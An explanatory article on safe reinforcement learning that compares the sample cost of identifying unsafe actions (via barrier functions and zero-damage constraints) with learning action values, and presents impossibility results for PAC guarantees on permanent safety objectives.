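# Is it easier to learn which actions are safe than to learn how valuable they are? The question in reinforcement learning

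## Safe actions, action values and what it means to learn them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The learner takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists games, robotics, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of large language models among the applications.

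Trial and error is a problem when some of the errors do harm. A robot that learns to cross a room by trying everything will eventually fall down the stairs. Safe reinforcement learning, the subfield that deals with this problem, gives the learner a second task besides collecting reward, which is to avoid actions that cause damage. The learner then has to find out both whether an action is safe and how much reward it will bring. Some researchers argue that safety is much easier to learn because it is a yes-or-no question, while reward is a number. Others have proved theorems that seem to show the opposite. Both sides rely on exact definitions of "safe" and "learned", but their definitions differ.

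### Markov decision processes and action values

The standard model of the learner's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a fixed probability of moving to each possible next state. It is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) simulate a robot that drives around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. A state is the robot's position and heading, rounded to a 21-by-21 grid of positions and 8 headings, which makes 3,528 states. An action is a new heading.

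In reinforcement learning the learner does not know these probabilities. It has only samples, which it gets by taking an action and seeing which state follows. Some theorems assume a generative model, a simulator that lets the learner pick any state and action and sample a next state, without first having to reach the state it picked.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. Researchers compare policies by adding up the rewards they collect. Since a run may go on forever, they usually multiply a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Discounting keeps the sum finite, but it also makes the distant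 future nearly irrelevant. A strict ban on damage normally has no discount, so a crash on step 10,000 violates it just as much as a crash on step 1.

The action value Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. A learner that knew all the action values could maximise its reward by picking, in each state, the action with the largest one. The values satisfy the Bellman equation:

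$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(S',a')\,\right]$$

R is the reward for the present step, S′ is the random next state, and 𝔼 is the average over the possible outcomes of that step. An action's value is therefore its average immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, applies the equation one observation at a time. After each step, it moves its estimate of Q*(s, a) a small part of the way towards the reward received plus γ times its highest estimate for any action in the new state. Because rewards and next states are random, each estimate is in effect an average of noisy observations.

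### Damage, and actions that lead to it

Rewards reflect danger only if the designer has designed them to. Castellano and colleagues therefore add a separate damage signal, which equals 1 if something unsafe has just happened and 0 otherwise. For the simulated robot, it equals 1 when the robot bumps into the obstacle or an outer wall.

An action can be dangerous without causing immediate damage. A driver who enters an icy bend too fast has not crashed yet, but may already be unable to avoid crashing. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) calls this "delayed danger". Castellano and colleagues include it in their definition of an unsafe state-action pair. Taking action a in state s is unsafe if it has a positive probability of causing damage at once or of leading to a state in which every action is unsafe. After an unsafe action, no later behaviour can reduce the probability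 of damage to zero. The lag of the MDP is the largest number of steps that may pass between an unsafe action and its damage.

An action is unsafe in this sense if it has any positive probability of an unsafe outcome, whether one in three or one in three billion. Safety therefore depends only on the action's support, which is the set of next states with positive probability, and on the damage that can occur on the way. Action values depend on the probabilities themselves.

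In a small example, a learner is in a state with two actions, "left" and "right". Left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.50 and 0 otherwise. Right gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.52, but with probability p it also moves the learner to a ledge, where the only available action always causes damage. Otherwise, both actions leave the learner in its current state. Right is unsafe if p is greater than zero, but the damage signal is always 0 on the step when the learner takes it, because the damage comes one step later. A learner that judged each action only by the signal on the same step would never learn that right is unsafe, however often it fell.

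To learn whether right is safe, the learner must determine whether p is exactly zero. Learning whether right is worth more than left requires telling two very similar noisy rewards apart. Neither answer determines the other, since right may well give more reward and still be unsafe.

### Zero damage, limited risk and limited cost

The strictest safety requirement is that damage has probability zero over the whole future. In the example, this rules out the action "right" for every positive p, even one in a billion.

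A chance constraint is looser because it permits damage with a probability below a stated limit, such as 1 in 100 for a whole run. Setting the limit for the run rather than for each step matters, because a 0.1% risk per step gives a 63% chance of at least one accident over 1,000 steps. Whether the learner may take right then depends on p and on how often the policy takes that action, so a list of safe and unsafe actions is not enough to decide.

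One of the most popular formulations, according to Wachi and colleagues, limits the expected total cost. Each step has a cost, and the sum of costs over a run, averaged across runs, must stay below a budget. An expected sum of costs has the same form as an expected sum of rewards, so the algorithms for rewards carry over with little change. But a limit on the average does not bound the cost of any single run, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes of its own guarantee. Suppose one policy incurs one unit of damage in every run, and another incurs none in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 units in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 1. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives this weakness as a reason for constraining the probability of a bad run directly.

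There are simple relations between these demands. If the cost is the number of damaging events, then

$$P(\text{at least one damaging event}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of damaging events}]$$

so a policy with an expected count of at most 0.01 also has at most a 1% chance of any damage. The converse fails, because the rare bad run may contain many events. At zero the differences vanish. The expected count is zero exactly when the probability of damage is zero, and Castellano and colleagues use this equivalence to rewrite an expected-cost problem as a yes-or-no one. As soon as the limit is above zero the formulations come apart, and the learner faces allowed-risk safety, in which some stated probability or amount of damage is acceptable.

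Whether the demand for safety applies only to the finished policy or also to the learning period is a separate question. Castellano and colleagues accept that some damage during training is unavoidable for a learner that starts with no model of its environment.

### What counts as having learned something

Learning in the limit is the weakest of the usual standards. It requires the learner's estimates to approach the truth as the number of observations grows without bound, but they may never be exactly right. Q-learning meets this standard if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and it keeps trying every action in every state. Its estimates then converge to the action values with probability one. Similarly, the running average of coin tosses gets closer to the coin's bias with more tosses, but keeps fluctuating around it.

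A yes-or-no question allows a stronger guarantee, because the learner's answer can become exactly right and stay right after a wait that is finite on average. A finite table that marks each state-action pair "safe" or "unsafe" can be learned in this sense. A finite average wait does not imply a maximum wait. For example, it takes six throws of a die on average to get the first six, but no fixed number of throws guarantees one.

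A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee fixes the number of samples, N, in advance. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) use a version with a chosen tolerance ε and failure probability δ. After N samples, the algorithm must output a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. They call an algorithm sample-efficient if N grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

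For action values such guarantees exist, and researchers know their cost quite precisely. With S states, A actions and a generative model, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the necessary and sufficient number of samples, up to logarithmic factors, at

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Halving the tolerance therefore quadruples the number of samples, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a thousand.

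A finite expected time does not imply a sample-efficient PAC guarantee. If p is one in a billion, the learner needs a billion tries of right on average to land on the ledge for the first time. This average is finite for every positive p, but it depends on p, which the learner does not know. The sample-efficient PAC standard requires a single N, computed from the size of the problem and the desired accuracy, that works for every environment of that size.

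### Detection and certification

A learner may have found every unsafe action without being able to tell that it has. Detection means that the learner has found all the unsafe actions, and certification means that it can also state, with known confidence, that none is left. Castellano and colleagues measure the time to detection, which is the time until the learner's table first agrees with the true one. The learner cannot tell when this happens because it has no copy of the true table. Formal learning theory, which studies when a stream of data can settle a hypothesis, has a similar distinction. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) contrasts identification in the limit with conclusive learning, in which the learner must also know that its answer is true.

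One damaging event proves an action unsafe, but no finite number of harmless trials proves it safe, because the danger may be too rare to have appeared. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that may or may not be able to land heads. If heads has any positive probability, endless tossing will eventually produce one, proving that heads is possible, but no finite run of tails can prove that it is impossible.

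Outside knowledge can close the gap. One kind is p_min, a known lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. If a coin's probability of heads is known to be either zero or at least 0.01, then after 459 tails in a row one can declare heads impossible with 99% confidence, because a coin that can land heads would produce such a run less than 1% of the time. Knowing the support also works, and more directly, because it specifies which states each action can lead to.

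In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove a formal version of the obstacle for a related task, certifying from samples alone that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability one. Their counterexample has three states, and the process gets stuck in one of them unless it takes a transition of tiny probability to the target. Until that transition appears in the samples, the data look the same as data from a system in which the target is out of reach. For 95% confidence, the learner needs about 3,000 samples if the transition has probability 0.001, and about 3 million if it has probability one in a million. No sample size calculated only from the number of states, the number of actions and the confidence can therefore suffice, but if p_min is known, certification is possible after a calculable number of samples. The ledge is something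 to avoid rather than reach, but a rare transition can go unseen there too.

A hidden transition affects estimates of action values much less than judgments of safety. If rewards are bounded, a sufficiently rare event hardly changes the expected discounted return, so an estimate that ignores it can still be within ε of the true value. But if the event causes damage, ignoring it means wrongly judging that the action has zero probability of damage.

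### Who holds what

Castellano and colleagues hold that finding safe actions is "fundamentally different (and easier to solve)" than finding the best one, and they prove that a simple algorithm detects all unsafe state-action pairs in finite expected time. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) also treats safety as a yes-or-no question, for deterministic systems. Yang and colleagues take the opposite view, proving that no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for an objective such as "never reach state q" over an unlimited future unless it has some prior knowledge of the environment. A third approach is shielding (Alshiekh and co-authors, 2018, cited by Wachi and colleagues), in which a component blocks or replaces actions that fail a safety check. The check is computed separately from the reward and rests on knowledge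 that people supply, so the learner does not have to discover danger itself.

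## The case that unsafe actions are easier to find than good ones

Castellano and colleagues argue that unsafe actions are easier to find than good ones because, if the rule is zero damage, one damaging event is enough to rule an action out, whereas a single reward is not enough to tell which of two actions is better. In *Assured RL*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) expected the search for policies that never cause damage to be "in practice, an easier task" than the search for high reward. They added proofs in 2021, together with Hancheng Min. In a 2023 University of Pittsburgh announcement, Juan Bazerque said that the results challenge the belief that "learning safe actions requires an unlimited number of trials".

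### Dropping an action at its first damage

The simplest setting for the argument is the multi-armed bandit, which has K actions, called arms, and no states to move between. In each round, the learner pulls one arm and observes the outcome. In the safety version that Castellano and colleagues study, pulling arm a causes damage with a fixed probability μₐ that the learner does not know. With zero tolerance for damage, an arm is unsafe if μₐ is greater than zero.

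Their algorithm keeps a list of arms that have not caused damage, which at the start includes every arm. In each round, the learner pulls an arm from the list and deletes it if damage follows. It never deletes a safe arm, because safe arms never cause damage. It suffers at most one damaging event per unsafe arm, because it deletes the arm after the first.

Pulls of unsafe arms that happen to do no harm still count as exposure, which is the number of times the learner takes an unsafe action while learning. Suppose arm a is unsafe. The learner pulls it n times before deleting it if the first n − 1 pulls are harmless and the next one is not, which has probability (1 − μₐ)ⁿ⁻¹μₐ. This is the same distribution as the wait for the first six with a die, and its mean is 1/μₐ. Adding up the unsafe arms gives a ceiling on the expected exposure:

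$$\mathbb{E}[\text{exposure}] \le \sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}} \frac{1}{\mu_a}$$

The ceiling holds after any number of rounds and for any way of choosing among the remaining arms. Suppose three of ten arms are unsafe, with damage probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. The learner will pull unsafe arms at most 10 + 20 + 100 = 130 times on average, and will suffer damage at most three times. The arm least likely to cause damage accounts for 100 of those 130 pulls.

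These figures don't limit how long the learner takes to find the three arms. A learner that happened to favour the safe arms might not pull an unsafe one for a very long time. Castellano and colleagues therefore require it to keep trying every remaining arm. If n arms remain, the learner must give each a probability of at least λ/n of being pulled next, where λ is between 0 and 1. Choosing uniformly at random corresponds to λ = 1.

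Let M of the K arms be unsafe, each with a damage probability of at least μ_low. At the start, a pull exposes an unsafe arm with probability at least λMμ_low/K, so the expected wait for the first discovery is at most K/(λMμ_low). There are then K − 1 arms left, of which M − 1 are unsafe, and the same reasoning bounds the next wait. The sum of all the waits is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{1}{\lambda\mu_{low}}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\frac{K-i}{M-i} = \frac{1}{\lambda\mu_{low}}\left[M + (K-M)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1M\right)\right]$$

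With ten arms and uniform choice, this comes to about 1,580 rounds. The last unsafe arm takes 800 of them to find, because by then the learner chooses safe arms in seven rounds out of eight.

### Why regret grows and exposure does not

Research on bandits usually measures a learner by its regret, the reward it loses compared with always pulling the best arm. Castellano and colleagues contrast their upper bound on exposure with Lai and Robbins's classic 1985 result on regret. For any learner that performs well on all bandit problems of a given kind, expected regret keeps growing, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

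A learner looking for the best arm must occasionally return to arms that look inferior, because a run of bad luck can make the best arm look poor. If it dropped arms for good after finitely many disappointing pulls, it might drop the best one. Most of these return visits lose reward. In the safety problem, the learner never needs to retry a deleted arm, because bad luck cannot make a safe arm cause damage. It keeps pulling the seven safe arms forever without proving them safe, but these pulls do no harm and add nothing to the exposure.

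This contrast depends on noise in the rewards. If each arm always paid the same amount, one pull of each would reveal the best arm and regret would stop growing. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (a CMDP is an MDP with constraints), mention algorithms whose regret is nearly constant in deterministic environments. The contrast also depends on zero tolerance for damage. If a little damage is allowed, one damaging event no longer proves an arm unsafe, and Castellano and colleagues have to replace the deletion rule with a statistical test.

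### Separating safety from reward

In an MDP, danger can be delayed, and the learner also has a reward to maximise. Castellano and colleagues build the ban on damage into the reward by adding the term log(1 − D) at every step, where D is the damage signal. The term is 0 when D = 0 and minus infinity when D = 1. A policy with any positive probability of ever causing damage therefore has an expected total of minus infinity, while every other policy keeps its ordinary value. Maximising the new total gives the best policy among the safe ones.

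In the ledge example, an infinite penalty for damage rules out going right for every positive p, but a large finite penalty does not. With p = 0.0001 and a penalty of 100, the expected penalty for going right is about 0.01 per try, which is less than the 0.02 of extra reward. A learner that maximised its total reward would keep going right until it fell.

The penalised value of a policy π splits into two parts:

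$$\tilde{Q}^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) + B^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad B^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\log(1-D_{t+1})\right]$$

Q^π is the ordinary expected discounted reward, and B^π is the barrier function, which contains only the penalties. Castellano and colleagues call this decomposition the separation principle. The proof has two cases. If the policy is safe from (s, a) onwards, the barrier is 0 and the two sides agree. Otherwise the barrier is minus infinity, and so is the left-hand side, because bounded rewards with a discount factor below 1 have a finite sum, which cannot cancel the barrier.

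B^π does not depend on rewards, so a learner can find out which actions are safe before anyone has decided what task it should perform, and use the result for every task in the same environment. It needs to learn B*, the largest barrier that any policy achieves. B*(s, a) is minus infinity if (s, a) is an unsafe state-action pair, and 0 if some way of continuing avoids damage with certainty. In the 2020 paper, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada relate the barrier to the probability of ever suffering damage. A policy's barrier is 0 exactly when this probability is 0, and does not otherwise depend on how large the probability is.

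### An update without averaging

The optimal barrier obeys a Bellman equation much like the one for action values:

$$B^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log(1-D) + \max_{a'} B^*(S',a')\right]$$

The equation has no discount factor. Both terms inside the brackets can only be 0 or minus infinity, so if any possible outcome is minus infinity, the average is too, however improbable that outcome is. Taking the average therefore has the same effect as taking the worst case.

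To learn B* from experience, the learner starts with B = 0 for every pair and, after each step from s to s′ with damage signal d, applies one line:

$$B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \log(1-d) + \max_{a'} B(s',a')$$

Unlike Q-learning, the barrier update needs no step size, because it has no noise to average out. B(s, a) stays at 0 unless the learner marks the pair by setting B to minus infinity, where it remains. The learner marks a pair when it has just seen damage or has arrived in a state whose actions are all marked already.

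The learner never marks a safe pair. Suppose every mark so far is correct, which is trivially true at the start, and consider the next one. If the learner makes it after seeing the action cause damage, the action is unsafe. If the learner makes it because every action in s′ is marked, then s′ has no safe action, since those marks are correct. The learner has just seen the action lead to s′, so the action is again unsafe by definition. The new mark is therefore correct in both cases, and by induction every mark is correct.

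This argument depends on starting the table at 0. A table with minus infinity everywhere also satisfies the Bellman equation, and a learner that began there would never leave it. Starting from 0 means treating each action as safe until there is evidence against it. This keeps the learner from wrongly marking safe state-action pairs as unsafe, but it is also why the learner takes unsafe actions while it is learning.

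In the ledge example, the learner marks the ledge's only action the first time it tries it. The ledge then has no unmarked action, so the learner marks right as well the next time that action leads there. With a generative model, the learner can sample the ledge directly and will usually mark its action within a few draws. Right then needs about 1/p tries on average. A learner that can only reach the ledge by falling needs two falls, or about 2/p tries, because the ledge still has B = 0 when the learner makes the update for right on the first fall. It could avoid the second fall by storing its past steps and applying the update to them again.

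### How long it takes to find every unsafe pair

Castellano and colleagues prove their bound for a learner with a generative model. In each round, it picks a pair at random from those it has not marked, samples one transition and applies the update. T is the first round at which its table equals B*. With |S| states, |A| actions and lag L, they show that

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{p_{min}}\,\log\left(|S||A|+1\right)$$

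The proof treats the MDP as a series of bandits. It sorts the states with no safe action into L layers. The first layer holds the states in which every action can cause damage immediately. A state belongs to the second layer if each of its actions can either cause damage or lead into the first layer, and later layers follow the same pattern. All other states have at least one safe action, though they may also have unsafe ones.

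A slower learner could work through the layers in order, ignoring information about each layer until it has marked all the pairs in the one before. It would turn last to the unsafe actions in states that also offer a safe one. Each of these L + 1 stages is a bandit problem whose arms are the unmarked pairs, of which there are at most |S||A|. Trying an unsafe pair from the current stage leads, with probability at least p_min, either to damage or to a layer the learner has already finished. The bandit bound then limits the expected length of the stage to |S||A|/p_min times the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … up to at most 1/(|S||A|). Multiplying by the number of stages and replacing the sum with a logarithm gives the slower learner's bound.

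The original learner cannot be slower than this. If both learners see the same sequence of samples, at every moment the original has marked every pair that the slow one has marked, because it ignores none of the evidence.

The last step of the statement replaces the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n by log(n + 1), which is correct for logarithms to base 2 but not for natural logarithms. At n = 1, the sum is 1, while the natural logarithm of 2 is only about 0.69. Also, p_min has to be a lower bound on the probability of damage wherever damage is possible, as well as on the probabilities of moving from state to state.

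Exposure cannot exceed the number of rounds the learner needs to find every unsafe pair, so the same expression bounds the expected exposure. Multiplying it by 1 + log(1/δ) gives a number of samples after which the table is complete with probability at least 1 − δ. Because L is at most the number of states, a learner that knew p_min could substitute the number of states for L, compute a sufficient number of samples in advance, and stop there, certifying at that confidence level that the table is complete. A learner in an unknown environment usually doesn't know p_min, and the opposing case starts from this problem.

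This bound depends heavily on the generative model. Zuo and colleagues study a learner without one. It plays episodes of fixed length from a given starting state. Each action has an average cost, and an action is unsafe if its cost exceeds a known threshold or if it may lead to a state without any safe action. If an action is dangerous only because of where it may lead, they measure how hard it is to detect as the difficulty of detecting the bad next state divided by the probability of reaching that state. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.01 to a state whose only action leads with probability 0.01 to the ledge. With a generative model, a learner can test each link separately and needs a few hundred samples. Without one, it needs about 100 × 100 = 10,000 tries of the first action, because only about one try in a hundred reaches the second state. The number of tries multiplies with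 each rare step, whereas in the bound of Castellano and colleagues each extra step of lag only adds a term.

Zuo and colleagues also show that no better method would need substantially fewer tries. They construct a family of tree-shaped MDPs in which any valid rule for eliminating unsafe actions needs, on average, at least a constant multiple of their measure times log(1/δ) tries. Their result supports half of Castellano and colleagues' claim, that the number of tries is finite and does not depend on the rewards, but it also confirms that the factor 1/p is unavoidable.

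### Only the support matters

Like safety itself, B* depends only on which outcomes are possible, so a learner can work it out without knowing how probable each one is. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) presents a separate method based on this. The learner samples every state-action pair N times, records the next states and damage signals it sees, and uses only that record to work out which pairs are safe. Its probability estimates may be far off, but the result is exactly right as long as every possible outcome has appeared at least once.

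The required N follows from a short calculation. If an outcome has a probability of at least p_min, the chance of missing it in N tries is at most (1 − p_min)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−N·p_min). There are at most 2|S|²|A| combinations of state, action, next state and damage signal, so the chance of missing any possible one is at most 2|S|²|A| times as large. This product is below δ if

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p_{min}}\ln\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

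For an MDP with 3,528 states and 8 actions, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is about 2,200 tries per state-action pair. The lag between an action and the damage it causes does not affect N, because the learner can trace danger backwards through the transitions it has already recorded, without further samples. The method also covers a rule that allows up to a fixed number of damaging events per run. The learner then computes the smallest allowance with which each action is safe, which also depends only on the support.

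Castellano and colleagues describe the task as "detecting transitions rather than estimating them". Detection can take far fewer tries. A learner needs about 300 tries to see an outcome of probability 0.01 at least once with 95% confidence, but about 38,000 to estimate that probability to within a tenth of its value with the same confidence.

Once the possible outcomes of every action are known, deciding what is safe is a search through a graph. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) study how to find the states from which a safe policy exists, given each action's possible outcomes but not their probabilities. They show that a popular algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case and point to a linear-time alternative. They also offer a new algorithm that takes polynomial time in the worst case but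 is faster in practice than the linear one.

A worst-case guarantee on reward, like one on safety, takes little data to learn because it depends only on the support, meaning which next states are possible, and not on their probabilities. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) replaces chance with an opponent that always picks the worst possible next state. If the rewards are known, the discounted reward that a learner can secure against this opponent depends only on the support. The same is true if the opponent becomes an ally that always picks the best next state. The paper uses these two values to discard actions that the best policy would never take, before any data is collected. Safety has the advantage because people usually want a worst-case guarantee for damage and an average for rewards.

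### Comparing the two costs

Castellano and colleagues compare their bound with the number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy, and call safety "much more efficient" to learn. Both expressions contain the factor |S||A|, so the comparison for each state-action pair is between (L + 1)/p_min and 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). The following figures use a lag of L = 5, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, and omit constants and logarithms.

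| Smallest non-zero probability p_min | Samples per pair to find the unsafe pairs | Samples per pair for a near-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 6,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.00006 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 6,000,000 | 100,000 |

Learning which actions are safe takes far fewer samples than learning their values if the rarest transition happens once in a hundred tries. The two take the same number of samples when that probability is about six in a hundred thousand, and at one in a million, learning which actions are safe takes 60 times as many.

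The crossover depends heavily on γ and ε. With γ = 0.99, which makes the learner look about ten times as far ahead, a near-optimal policy takes 100 million samples per pair, and learning which actions are safe takes fewer until p_min falls below about 6 in 100 million. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a near-optimal policy takes only 1,000 samples per pair, and learning which actions are safe takes more once p_min is below 0.006. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values at γ = 0.9 lie between 0 and 10, so ε = 1 still limits the error to a tenth of the range. The designer can accept a rougher policy by raising ε when samples run short, but can't choose p_min.

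The formula for near-optimal policies also describes the hardest MDP of a given size, while the one for safety depends on the particular environment. Many environments are much easier than the hardest one, both for learning rewards and for learning safety. If left gave a reward one time in ten and right nine times in ten, a handful of tries would usually show which is better. The safety formula uses p_min, the smallest probability anywhere in the MDP, including transitions between harmless states. The learner can find all the unsafe pairs without ever seeing those harmless transitions, so the formula overstates how long it takes. Castellano and colleagues call their bound loose.

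In the ledge example with p = 0.01, a learner that already knows the ledge is deadly needs about 100 tries of right on average to discover that it is unsafe, and about 300 to have a 95% chance of discovering it. Telling the mean rewards of 0.50 and 0.52 apart takes many more tries. Each reward is 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is about 0.5, and the difference between two averages of n rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.71/√n. For the better action to have the higher average 95% of the time, that standard deviation must be no more than about 0.012, which requires about 3,400 tries of each action, or roughly ten times the 300 needed for safety. If p is below about one in a thousand, however, the learner will know which action has the higher mean reward before it knows that one of them is deadly.

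A single algorithm can also finish learning which actions are unsafe while its value estimates are still converging. Castellano and colleagues combine the barrier update with Q-learning, so that a pair marked unsafe gets an action value of minus infinity and the learner never chooses it again. Every unsafe pair reaches this exact value in finite expected time, whereas the values of the safe pairs converge to the truth only in the limit, as in ordinary Q-learning. The learner still needs reward learning, but safety learning can shrink the part of the problem in which it has to compare rewards.

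### The robot experiment

Castellano and colleagues used their simulated robot to test whether this shrinking helps in practice. The robot chooses one of 8 headings every half second, so its 3,528 states make 28,224 state-action pairs. To learn the barrier, they ran episodes from random starting states, and the robot picked at random among the actions it had not marked. Each episode ended after 100 steps or at the first collision.

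They then trained two Q-learners, with the same settings, to move the robot from one corner to a circle of radius 0.5 near the next. On each step, the reward was minus the distance to the circle's centre, with an extra 100 for reaching the goal and minus 100 for a crash. One learner was a standard Q-learner. The other, which they call the assured agent, already had the barrier and chose only among unmarked actions. At several stages of training, they ran each agent 100 times without exploratory moves.

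The assured agent reached the goal in all 100 runs at every stage. The standard agent reached it in 49 of 100 runs after both 20,000 and 50,000 training episodes. The assured agent usually needed fewer steps as well. It also kept further away from the obstacle, probably because of the grid. All positions within a grid cell count as the same state, so one collision from the worst corner of a cell is enough to mark that heading as unsafe for the whole cell.

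Zuo and colleagues give a theoretical reason why banning unsafe actions may speed up reward learning. The ban can remove random branches from the environment, and rewards that vary less are easier to learn. If no safe policy has any randomness in its total reward, the regret of their algorithm grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of episodes. But their regret bound has a second term for identifying the unsafe actions, and they prove that some regret of this kind remains even in that case.

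In the robot experiment, the assured agent learned its barrier over two million episodes before the comparison began. That is 40 times as many episodes as the standard agent had received by the last stage at which it still failed half the time. Castellano and colleagues leave these episodes out of the comparison, so the results show that a learner does better with a known barrier, but not whether learning the barrier and the task together takes fewer episodes than learning the task alone. Each collision during the two million episodes marks a state-action pair that the robot will not choose again while it has an unmarked alternative. This limits the number of collisions to 28,224, apart from those in episodes that started in states where a collision was unavoidable.

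The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, since the robot learned from whole episodes rather than a generative model, and its real position was continuous. The table was also small, with 28,224 entries. For state spaces too large for a table, Castellano, Min and colleagues later developed learned safety critics based on the same barrier. Since the barrier does not depend on the reward, the robot could have reused what it learned over the two million episodes for any other task in the same room, but the experiment included only one task.

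## The case that permanent safety cannot be guaranteed from finite data

A learner that marks unsafe actions as it finds them will find them all in finite time on average, but it cannot tell when it has done so. Yang and colleagues prove that, without outside knowledge, no learner can guarantee after a number of samples fixed in advance that its policy is nearly as safe as possible over an unlimited future. Such guarantees exist for discounted reward, so by this measure reward is easier to learn than permanent safety, which seems to reverse the ranking of Castellano and colleagues.

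### Objectives that a fixed horizon settles

The theorem concerns objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about endless sequences of states. LTL combines facts about single states with words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", so "never reach q" becomes "always not q". The learner tries to maximise the probability that its run satisfies the formula. The formula might be "the pole is always up" for balancing a pole, or "eventually reach the goal" for a car that has to climb a hill.

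Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL objective has a sample-efficient PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps H after which every run has either satisfied or violated it for good. "Avoid q for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "never reach q" is not, because a run that has avoided q for a million steps may still reach it on the next one. "Eventually reach h" is not finitary either, because a run that has not yet reached h may still do so.

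The negative half of the theorem holds for every non-finitary formula. It holds even for learners with a generative model, which Castellano and colleagues also assume for their bound on detection time. The difficulty therefore does not come from having to reach the right states.

### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two MDPs, each with a starting state g, a harmless state h and a damaging state q. The learner has two actions in g. In the first MDP, action 1 leads to h with probability p and action 2 leads to q with probability p; otherwise, the learner stays in g. In the second MDP, the two actions swap roles. Once the learner reaches h or q in either MDP, it stays there forever.

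In the first MDP, the policy "always take action 1" never reaches q. In the second, it reaches q with certainty, because an event with probability p on every step eventually happens. Every policy eventually leaves g, so its probabilities of avoiding q in the two MDPs add up to 1. A policy that is very likely to avoid q in one MDP is therefore very unlikely to avoid it in the other.

To choose between them, the learner has to see at least one transition out of g. In N samples, the chance of this is at most

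$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each of N independent samples has probability p of being informative, the chance of getting at least one informative sample is 63% when p = 0.001 and N = 1,000. With the same N and p = 0.000001, it is 0.1%. A million samples would raise that chance to 63%, but if p is 0.000000001, the chance is again 0.1%. For any fixed N, a small enough p makes the chance arbitrarily small.

A learner that has seen only g has the same data in both MDPs. It can do no better than guess, so in at least one of the two it picks a bad policy with probability at least one half. Its overall chance of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, the learner needs

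$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For δ = 0.05, the required number of samples N is 230 if p = 0.01 and about 2.3 million if p = 0.000001. N grows without limit as p shrinks, but a PAC guarantee computes N from quantities that do not change with p. No formula in those quantities can therefore give a large enough N for every p, even if it grows much faster than a polynomial.

To extend the result to every other non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues prove that each one has a loop that gives one verdict if the run repeats it forever, but that the run can leave at any time and get the opposite verdict. They then label the states of the mirror-image MDPs so that waiting in g corresponds to going round the loop.

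They also tested whether existing algorithms have this problem. They combined five ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with three learning rules, and ran the resulting 15 algorithms on the mirror-image MDPs with the objective "eventually reach h". They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and allowed up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples an algorithm needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. A second environment, a grid with trapping cells, gave similar results. Someone who does not know p cannot tell from these results how many samples will be enough.

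Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) reached a related result at the same time in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the learner can stay in its current state or move to another, and exactly one of the two states carries a small probability of damage on every step. Their PAC guarantee lets the algorithm revise its policy forever and limits only the total number of bad policies it produces. They prove that no algorithm can bound even this total in advance for all safety requirements. Their proof shows that some safety requirement is unlearnable, whereas Yang and colleagues determine whether each formula is learnable.

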